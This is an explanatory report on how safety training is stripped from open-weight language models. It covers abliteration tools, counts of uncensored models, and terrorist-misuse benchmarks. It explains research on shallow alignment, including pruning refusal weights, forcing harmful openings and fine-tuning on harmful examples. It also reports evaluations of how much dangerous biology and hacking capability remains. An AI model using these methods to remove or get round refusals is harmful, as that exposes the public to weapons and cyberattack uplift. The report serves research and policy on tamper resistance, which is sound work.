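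For more than a year the edit still took expertise. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of modified models, says that before November 2025 it required a working knowledge of a model's internals. A free tool released late that year reduced it to a single command. WXXI News quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, as saying that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do a job that once took a senior data scientist. His company sells protection against such misuse, and his claim probably holds only for small models, since a 70-billion-weight model needs at least 35 gigabytes of memory, too much for a cheap laptop.

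In May 2026, Financial Times reporters used the tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal dose of poison. The article gives no refusal rates or ability scores, so the test is better evidence of how fast the tool is than of how well it works.

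The previous section's estimate for a newcomer training a 70-billion-weight model was about $1,800, nearly all of it for two days of labour. If a tool cuts the labour to half an hour at the same $100 an hour, the total is about $55, including computing. An inexperienced person can then remove refusals in an hour or less instead of days, provided that the tool supports the model and the person has a machine large enough to run it.

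The average wait for an abliterated version of a new model has also fallen, from more than 24 days in 2024 to under three days now, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on a WIRED article and research by the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism. The tool's author told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Nobody appears to have checked that claim independently.

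### Counting the altered models

Most altered models are on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Published counts differ by a factor of eight, mainly because they measure different things. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 preprint, searched the site for keywords associated with removing safeguards. 10a Labs ran a similar search, then used a language model to sort the results. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports Tech Against Terrorism's count of models whose pages advertise them as uncensored.

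| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) | September 2025 | Models and copies found by keyword | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models, any method | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 (about 600 in 2024) |
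| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool, by its author's own count | Over 3,500 |
| CBS News | Late September 2026 | Models advertised as uncensored | Over 29,000 |

Keyword searches overcount altered models. 10a Labs discarded about 30% of its initial 17,727 candidates as false matches, so the figure of 29,000 may include many models with little or nothing removed. There are also far fewer distinct altered models than files, because others repackage each original an average of 2.4 times.

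The growth in altered models is easier to establish than their total number. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for 54% of new original models in the first quarter of 2026.

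These figures imply about 1,500 new originals by early March, perhaps 800 of them made with the tool. The tool's author claims more than 3,500 by May, over four times the rough March estimate of 800. Two more months of growth could explain part of the difference, and he may also be counting repackaged copies.

He also claimed 13 million downloads, but downloads don't measure the number of users. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* explains that Hugging Face publishes downloads per model, not per person, and that someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each time downloads it again. The count also misses people who use a copy someone else hosts.

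Easier removal only partly explains the spread of altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use them, and judged 25% of these applications explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the tool existed and coincided with the growth of a service that lets people install compressed models with one command. Size also matters, since 41% of the altered models have 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer.

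### Testing altered models on terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the pilot of a terrorist misuse benchmark published in July 2026, describes almost 2,500 prompts put to 27 models, each a single question with no follow-up. About a third of the answers gave what the organisation calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. A search for refusal phrases would have counted those answers as refusals.

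Two of the 27 were abliterated models, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the prompts were spread evenly, each model received about 92, which gives a margin of error of at most about 10 points at 95% confidence. The gap between these two and the other models is far too large to be chance. But two models are a small sample, and the press release doesn't include their rates before the edit.

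The pilot tested only single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 types of misuse, so Tech Against Terrorism describes the results as a conservative floor. That is reasonable for the intact models, because rephrasing a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, and persistent users would probably raise it further. The abliterated models were already close to maximum compliance.

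A second edition, published in October, adds the missing comparison of a model before and after the edit. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before and about 3 afterwards, CBS News reports. The score reflects how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects, so a 3 means the edited model almost never refuses. It doesn't measure whether the answers would work. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, the organisation tested 162 models on 627 questions and ranked 134 of them, and only two passed, both made by Anthropic. Every abliterated model failed. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists using the models it tested, apart from one chatbot that a self-described Nazi had built from an altered model and was selling for $14.88.

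*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a similar change on less extreme requests, about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of these requests and altered models with 74.1% on average. Altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. Some of the models had been altered by methods other than abliteration.

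### What hosting sites do

Tech Against Terrorism wants public sites to ban models without safeguards. Hugging Face told CBS News that it moderates continuously and acts on models that break its content policy, but it rejects the idea that "abliterated" means "harmful". It cited its investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, when advanced closed models mistook the work for an attack and refused to help, so its staff used Chinese open-weight models. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content directly supporting unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

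Deleting a model from one site has limited effect once others have copied it. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts had made 11%, and its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. Copies of the same originals can survive under other accounts and on other sites. The tool's author told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available even if Hugging Face and similar sites take abliterated models down.

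## Why safety training is easy to undo

Fine-tuning and refusal-direction editing both remove refusals in minutes and leave most of a model's other abilities intact, which suggests that safety training doesn't change a model thoroughly. In 2024, several teams looked inside safety-trained models, and each found that the training had made only a small change.

### The first few words of an answer

Each token a model writes depends on everything before it, so the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model 330 harmful requests. These were the same requests used in the 2023 study, also led by Xiangyu Qi, that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma chat model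 began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

The team then forced the base versions of both models, which never went through safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. Without the forced opening, the base Llama model gave the worst-rated kind of answer to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate was 2.1%. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training text contains many refusals, so a base model can already continue one sensibly. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

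Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Stage | Harmful opening | The rest, given that opening | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
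| After safety training | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| After a little fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |

To see whether real models look like this, the team compared the chat and base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token w, and the sum runs over every possible next token. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. For both Llama and Gemma it was much larger at the first few tokens than later on.

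The team also supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and let the Llama chat model continue. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with 40. The usual training methods give a model little practice at recovering from such a start. People who write example refusals don't begin by answering the question and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model soon opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so raters have almost no harmful continuations to mark down.

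Fine-tuning acts most strongly on the same few tokens. Training tries to reduce an error of −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token in the example. The error is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 6.9 when p = 0.001. A model that refuses firmly gives the opening of a compliant answer a very low probability, so fine-tuning makes its largest corrections there. When the team fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

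The best evidence that the opening matters is an experiment in which the team protected it. They repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. The attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.2% with the weak penalty on every token. Like mixing safety examples into a customer's data, this defence works only if the developer runs the training.

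Safety training has some effect past the opening of an answer. Even when the Llama model's answer began with 40 tokens of a harmful response, it did not get the worst harmfulness rating 43% of the time, although some of those cases may have been weak answers rather than refusals. The token measurements show where in the answer safety training has its effect, but not which weights are responsible.

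### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for the weights responsible for refusals in the 7- and 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight on how much it matters when the model refuses harmful requests and, separately, on how much it matters when the model answers ordinary ones. They then selected the weights that ranked high on the first score but not on the second.

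Those weights made up about 3% of the model. After the researchers set them to zero, the attack success rate rose from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six tests of general ability stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original 7-billion-weight model. They repeated the search on whole patterns of weights, the kind that make up LoRA add-ons, and found that removing about 2.5% of the patterns was enough.

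The success rates may be somewhat too high. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a method that Souly and colleagues found overstates success. Removing weights can also make answers worse. One variant of the edit left accuracy at 0.58 and reached a success rate of 71%, which is perhaps a better estimate of what the edit achieves without damaging the model.

To preserve accuracy, the team had to exclude the weights that matter for ordinary answers from removal. When they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without that step, accuracy fell to about 0.35. A model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, so refusals depend on the same weights as everything else. The 3% does little besides produce refusals.

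If fine-tuning worked by damaging this small part, then freezing it should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tried this. They fine-tuned the smaller model on harmless instructions while holding its most refusal-relevant weights fixed, and measured the attack success rate in percent:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
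| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Fine-tuning on 100 examples removed most of the refusals even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. (These rates are far above the 16.1% that the 2023 study found for the same model after harmless fine-tuning, probably in part because it counted only the worst-rated answers.) Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the refusal mechanism and leaves the mechanism in place. The small share of weights therefore helps explain why direct editing works, but it cannot by itself explain why fine-tuning works.

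### A small addition to the computation

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training changes a model's internal computation. They built a small model and trained it on an artificial language in which every input combines a task with an object, and whether the input is safe depends on the combination. In English, "design a bike" and "give the history of bombs" would be safe, but "design a bomb" would be unsafe. They then used three standard methods to train the model to give an empty answer to the unsafe combinations.

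Afterwards the model's internal activity fell into two clusters, one for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs, and stronger training methods pushed the clusters further apart. The researchers found similar clusters in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, using 500 instructions in ordinary English. They also examined how the weights of individual layers had changed. If W is a layer's weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change that the training made, then the layer's output for an input x is

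output = Wx + ΔWx

This has the same form as a LoRA add-on. For safe inputs, ΔWx was close to zero, so the layer behaved almost as before. For unsafe inputs, it was larger and pushed the activity mostly in directions the original layer hardly used. One direction accounted for about 62% of the variation within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster, which fits the finding that a single direction can control most refusals.

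The change behaves like an add-on, so the researchers could strengthen or weaken it by multiplying ΔW by a number. Raising the number from 0 to 1 moved the clusters further apart. Raising it above 1 made the weakest of the three training methods more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting performance on safe inputs.

Successful jailbreaks produced internal activity close to that of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect and the model carried out the unsafe task. The original computation still worked. However, Jain and colleagues focused on jailbreak prompts and did much of their analysis on a small model with an artificial language, so extending their explanation to fine-tuning is an inference.

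### Knowledge and a rule for using it

The three findings fit one explanation. Pre-training gives a model both its knowledge and the ability to write a refusal. Safety training adds a rule about when to refuse, and that rule involves only a small part of the model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, which on this view changes how often a model uses its existing abilities and adds few new ones.

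Undoing safety training takes little data because the examples do not have to teach the model any chemistry or programming. Every example of compliance, whatever its subject, teaches the model to start answering.

A model's ability to recognise harm seems to survive too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when a model is partway through a harmful answer, its internal activity indicates the harm more and more clearly as the answer goes on. This signal was much clearer at an inserted copy of the marker that opens the assistant's turn than at the ordinary tokens of the answer. A model can therefore keep writing an answer even when its internal activity contains information that the answer is harmful.

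If fine-tuning only weakens the connection between recognising harm and refusing, a little more training should restore refusals quickly. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which this happened.

This explanation is easy to oversimplify. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence applies to selected models and settings, and that finding a local mechanism for refusals does not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an unchanged model. Wei and colleagues' difficulty in separating refusals from general understanding also suggests that safety may not be a separate filter.

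### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data also erodes refusals. Qi and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because of how the answers in that data begin. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but harmless datasets often go straight to the answer. The model initially gives these direct openings a low probability, so training makes large changes to its predictions for the first few tokens, which may also disrupt the openings it uses to refuse.

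Fine-tuning can weaken safety training within a few updates. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on conversation summaries raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten updates and to 25.5% after more than 600. For a task of turning questions into database queries, the rate reached 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

In the same paper, the team also tried making the first few updates smaller. This cut the success rate from 23.4% to 3.8% after the summarising task and from 15.4% to 3.3% after the database task. It made no difference to fine-tuning on harmful examples, which still reached 89.4%. Accidental damage seems to come mostly from early updates that are too large, while harmful examples directly train the model to drop its safety behaviour.

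Gemma barely changed under the same harmless tasks, possibly because the researchers used smaller updates for it throughout. Its success rate rose from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%.

Other papers propose different causes. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes work in which a few unusual harmless examples pull the safety-relevant weights in the wrong direction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that narrower training data makes a model revert more strongly, so a company that trains on one repetitive task may do more damage than one with varied data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that harmless training at first leaves the safety-relevant weights alone, then gradually starts to change them. Its claim that the damage is inevitable holds only under the conditions it assumes, and a slow drift is hard to reconcile with a success rate that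 rises mostly in the first ten updates.

### Are larger models harder to alter?

If safety training adds a small rule, a larger model should not need many more examples to lose it than a smaller one, although each example takes more compute to process. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) predict in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that larger models return to their earlier behavior faster.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, and analyzes how its fit to the pre-training data and the safety data changes when further training adds a small third dataset. If the pre-training data is k times the size of the safety data, the paper's theorem implies that the fit to the safety data worsens roughly k times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches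 more. Since k is very large for real models, refusals should collapse long before general ability suffers. The theorem rests on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the researchers identify as their main theoretical weakness.

Their experiments agree with the prediction at small scale. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, larger models lost their safe behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. Versions of one small model pre-trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same pattern, with more pre-training leading to a faster initial fall. But Kimi K3 has 400 times as many weights as the largest of these models.

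Larger size does not seem to reliably protect a model's safety training. Fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Refusal-direction editing became less successful as size increased among the Llama 2 models, but not among the Qwen models.

Deliberately removing safety training can make a model more compliant with harmful requests than a model that never had any, so reverting to pre-training behaviour cannot fully explain the effect. The base Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, gave worst-rated answers to 68.6% of the harmful requests. The chat model gave them to 87.9% after six fine-tuning updates on harmful examples.

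### Does more safety training help?

More safety training of the same kind appears to help little. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. The faster loss means little on its own, because a safer model has more safety to lose, but the lower final safety is harder to dismiss. The team found the same effect with positive and negative film reviews, which suggests that it is a general property of fine-tuning and not specific to safety.

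Two papers explain why extra training may have little effect on the later parts of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a refusal has begun, the model already continues it correctly, so later tokens produce almost no error to learn from. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that the learning signal concentrates on early tokens, and attributes this to corrections weakening as they pass back through longer text.

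Changing the kind of training has a larger effect. Qi and colleagues further trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for this model and the original.

| Test | Original model | With deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning on conversation summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
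| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |

Deeper training nearly eliminated the damage from forced openings and harmless fine-tuning, but deliberate fine-tuning still removed more than half of the protection. The researchers had to add their examples to a finished model, so a developer who used them from the start might get stronger protection.

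Later methods change the model's behavior further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how strongly the model suppresses unsafe text at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100 the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted forced openings better. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. The trained models differ strongly from the base model throughout answers to harmful requests, but only slightly in answers to ordinary ones. Neither measurement tests how well a model resists deliberate fine-tuning, and in the Llama experiment a model that almost never complied after a forced opening still did so after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

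A more radical change is to build safety into pre-training instead of adding it afterwards. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1.7 billion weights in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and mixed in examples of refusals, starting at different points in a run of 600 billion tokens. Starting earlier did not reduce general ability. For models later fine-tuned on maths exercises, the abstract recommends starting 20% to 60% of the way through, but a chart caption favours the very beginning or 20%, so only 20% fits both.

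Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Sam and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model with no understanding of harmful content is more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their fine-tuning test used only harmless maths, which is much easier to withstand than training on harmful examples.

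## How much dangerous capability remains once refusals are gone

Removing refusals mainly exposes abilities the model already had. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may still lack the knowledge to help much with them, especially if it is small. Someone who holds the weights can also add abilities by training the model further on a dangerous subject, but this takes more data, money and skill than removing refusals.

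### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. As described earlier, they estimate that capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. For biology, they use questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test (WMDP) and 283 dangerous requests.

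The largest Llama model got 85% of the questions right and complied with 3% of the requests, so its capability was 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03. The team then fine-tuned it on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Accuracy stayed at 85% and compliance rose to 80%, so its capability rose to 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, a gap of 0.65. The smallest Llama model's capability rose from 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.01 to 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33, a gap of 0.32. The table shows the same calculation for ten of the models, using the published scores.

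| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Capability, before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57, then 0.57 | 0.02, then 0.58 | 0.01, then 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 0.66, then 0.67 | 0.03, then 0.70 | 0.02, then 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73, then 0.73 | 0.00, then 0.73 | 0.00, then 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82, then 0.82 | 0.18, then 0.78 | 0.15, then 0.64 | 0.49 |
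| Llama 405B | 0.85, then 0.85 | 0.03, then 0.80 | 0.03, then 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.51, then 0.45 | 0.74, then 0.51 | 0.38, then 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67, then 0.67 | 0.75, then 0.79 | 0.50, then 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.75, then 0.75 | 0.43, then 0.98 | 0.32, then 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.81, then 0.82 | 0.20, then 0.95 | 0.16, then 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84, then 0.84 | 0.21, then 0.92 | 0.18, then 0.77 | 0.60 |

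Among the Llama models, the gap between dangerous capability before and after fine-tuning doubles from the smallest to the largest, but the 70-billion-weight model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-weight one because it already answered 18% of the dangerous requests as released. After fine-tuning, the largest model's accuracy was 1.5 times the smallest's, and its compliance was 1.4 times as high. Greater knowledge therefore explains only about half of the rise in capability with size, and the rest comes from fine-tuning working better on the larger models.

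In the Qwen family, the gap widens with model size mainly because the larger models refuse more before fine-tuning. The 1.5-billion-weight model complied with 75% of the requests as released, so fine-tuning had few refusals left to remove. Its gap was only 0.03, but its capability before fine-tuning was 0.50, higher than that of the two smallest Llama models after fine-tuning. Capability after removal is therefore a better guide to the danger than the gap.

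The intact Llama models scored close to zero at every size except 70 billion weights. A developer that tests only intact models will miss the growth in what they could do without their safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in the published reports of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that these companies had tested their open models under deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards.

The 405-billion-weight model's size gave it little protection, since the team fine-tuned it on one machine with eight GPUs. They also trained it on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals of harmful requests, and its compliance with harmful requests still rose from 3% to 77%.

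### What the multiple-choice score misses

A model that knows nothing gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. A standard correction takes the guesses out:

knowledge = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The correction lowers the smallest Llama model's score from 0.57 to 0.43 and the largest one's from 0.85 to 0.80. The largest model's corrected score is nearly twice the smallest's, compared with one and a half times for raw accuracy.

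Long tasks would widen the difference further. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, and the model gets each one right as often as it gets a WMDP question right. The largest Llama model would then get the whole plan right 20% of the time (0.85<sup>10</sup>) and the smallest 0.4% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a person can catch some mistakes, but larger models probably have an even greater advantage on long tasks than this formula gives.

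Other weaknesses push the estimate up instead. Choosing one of four options is easier than writing usable instructions. The WMDP questions are also harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is too high if models are worse at answering dangerous ones. Real harm takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which neither score measures.

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't reveal damage to a model's writing, but the team's separate quality score, based on 100 trivia questions, does. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight Llama model's quality score fell from 0.93 to 0.70, although its WMDP accuracy stayed at 0.73. The largest model's score fell less, from 0.97 to 0.92. Refusal-direction editing lowered the Llama models' scores by at most two points and usually left them more compliant than fine-tuning did. Someone who fine-tunes carelessly may therefore end up with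 a worse assistant than its WMDP accuracy suggests, which is why TamperBench, a benchmark of tamper resistance, limits how much general ability a model may lose when its safety training is removed.

WMDP also leaves little room for stronger models to score higher. The 405-billion-weight Llama model is almost six times the size of the 70-billion-weight one but scored only three points higher, so the test would probably be a poor measure of the much stronger open models of 2026. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families of models, both with ordinary safety training.

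### Training gpt-oss for biology and hacking

The safety gap covers only capabilities a model already has. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI studied how much capability a determined attacker with the weights could add. It assumed the attacker had technical expertise and could collect specialist data, but could not build such a model from scratch.

After removing nearly all of the model's refusals, OpenAI used its best training methods to train the model further, once for biology and once for hacking. It compared the results with o3, one of its closed models, and with open models from other companies.

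The comparison mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level for biology in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The model learned to use a web browser while working on specialist biology problems. On a test of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the trained model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On the four tests that OpenAI ran itself, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three.

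OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser, so specialist training seems to have added less.

The hacking results were weaker. The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After OpenAI trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints.

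Most of the failures came from a lack of general competence. The model misjudged time limits, used its tools badly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Other methods of improving its performance added at most four points. OpenAI estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but repeated attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

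OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in biology or hacking, even after the extra training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not advance what open models can do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss with the extra training. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

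OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. The others could probably have scored higher with it too. However, gpt-oss clearly beat them on a new test built from unpublished laboratory procedures even before the extra training. OpenAI also says it may have missed some of gpt-oss's ability because it used little training data and simple tools.

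OpenAI acknowledges a weakness in the second question. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the best existing open model, a series of small steps can take open models past a dangerous level without any single release looking significant. For example, ten releases that each add three points would add 30 points in total. OpenAI therefore recommends judging absolute risk as well. Its finding on gpt-oss applies only to August 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since then.

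### Kimi K3 and hacking

Less than a year later, two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a much larger open model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). As noted earlier, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. It also tried to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, so at least for hacking, nobody needed to remove its refusals first.

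The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models earned credit in stages, from reproducing a crash up to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking the month before. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

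Kimi K3 did not complete a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest US models averaged 20. Its 32% therefore came entirely from the earlier stages. If the tries were independent, its true success rate for full exploits is probably below about 7%, though not necessarily zero.

The testers also had the model attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

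| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 41 flaws | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3's one complete attack matters more than the averages suggest. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it a way in. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the successful attack doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

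The testers switched off the external safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, which is roughly what a thief with the weights could use. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an ordinary user may get more help with hacking from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model.

The results for Kimi K3 are preliminary. Its hosting arrangements limited which tests the agencies could run, and they based its overall hacking estimate on the V8 test alone. They don't report trying to train the model further for hacking. OpenAI gained little from such training on gpt-oss, but a much larger model might respond differently.

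The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot, the model's developer, removed hacking-related data from the training of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The new model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Its failure rate was therefore twice as high, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

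### How many months open models trail closed ones

Closed models usually reach a new capability first. The lag until an open model matches them largely determines when that capability becomes available to people who face no external safeguards:

date available without safeguards ≈ date of the first closed model + lag + removal time

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous skill on 1 January, open-weight models lag by four months, and removing refusals takes two days. The skill would then be available without refusals on about 3 May. Doubling the removal time would delay this by only two days.

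Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability. On that index, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that in mid-2026, two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

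Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers an estimate by Mozilla. Mozilla based it on the longest tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months. The most recent estimate, from December, is in Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which measured the time from the first day a public closed model reached each open model's score to the day the open model's weights came out.

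| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

Open models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out, but the government testers found it significantly below the leading models in hacking. The figure for K3.1 Pro could be even more misleading about hacking, because its developer held back hacking data. It is unclear whether the hacking lag is still shrinking, since AISI and Epoch AI used different tests.

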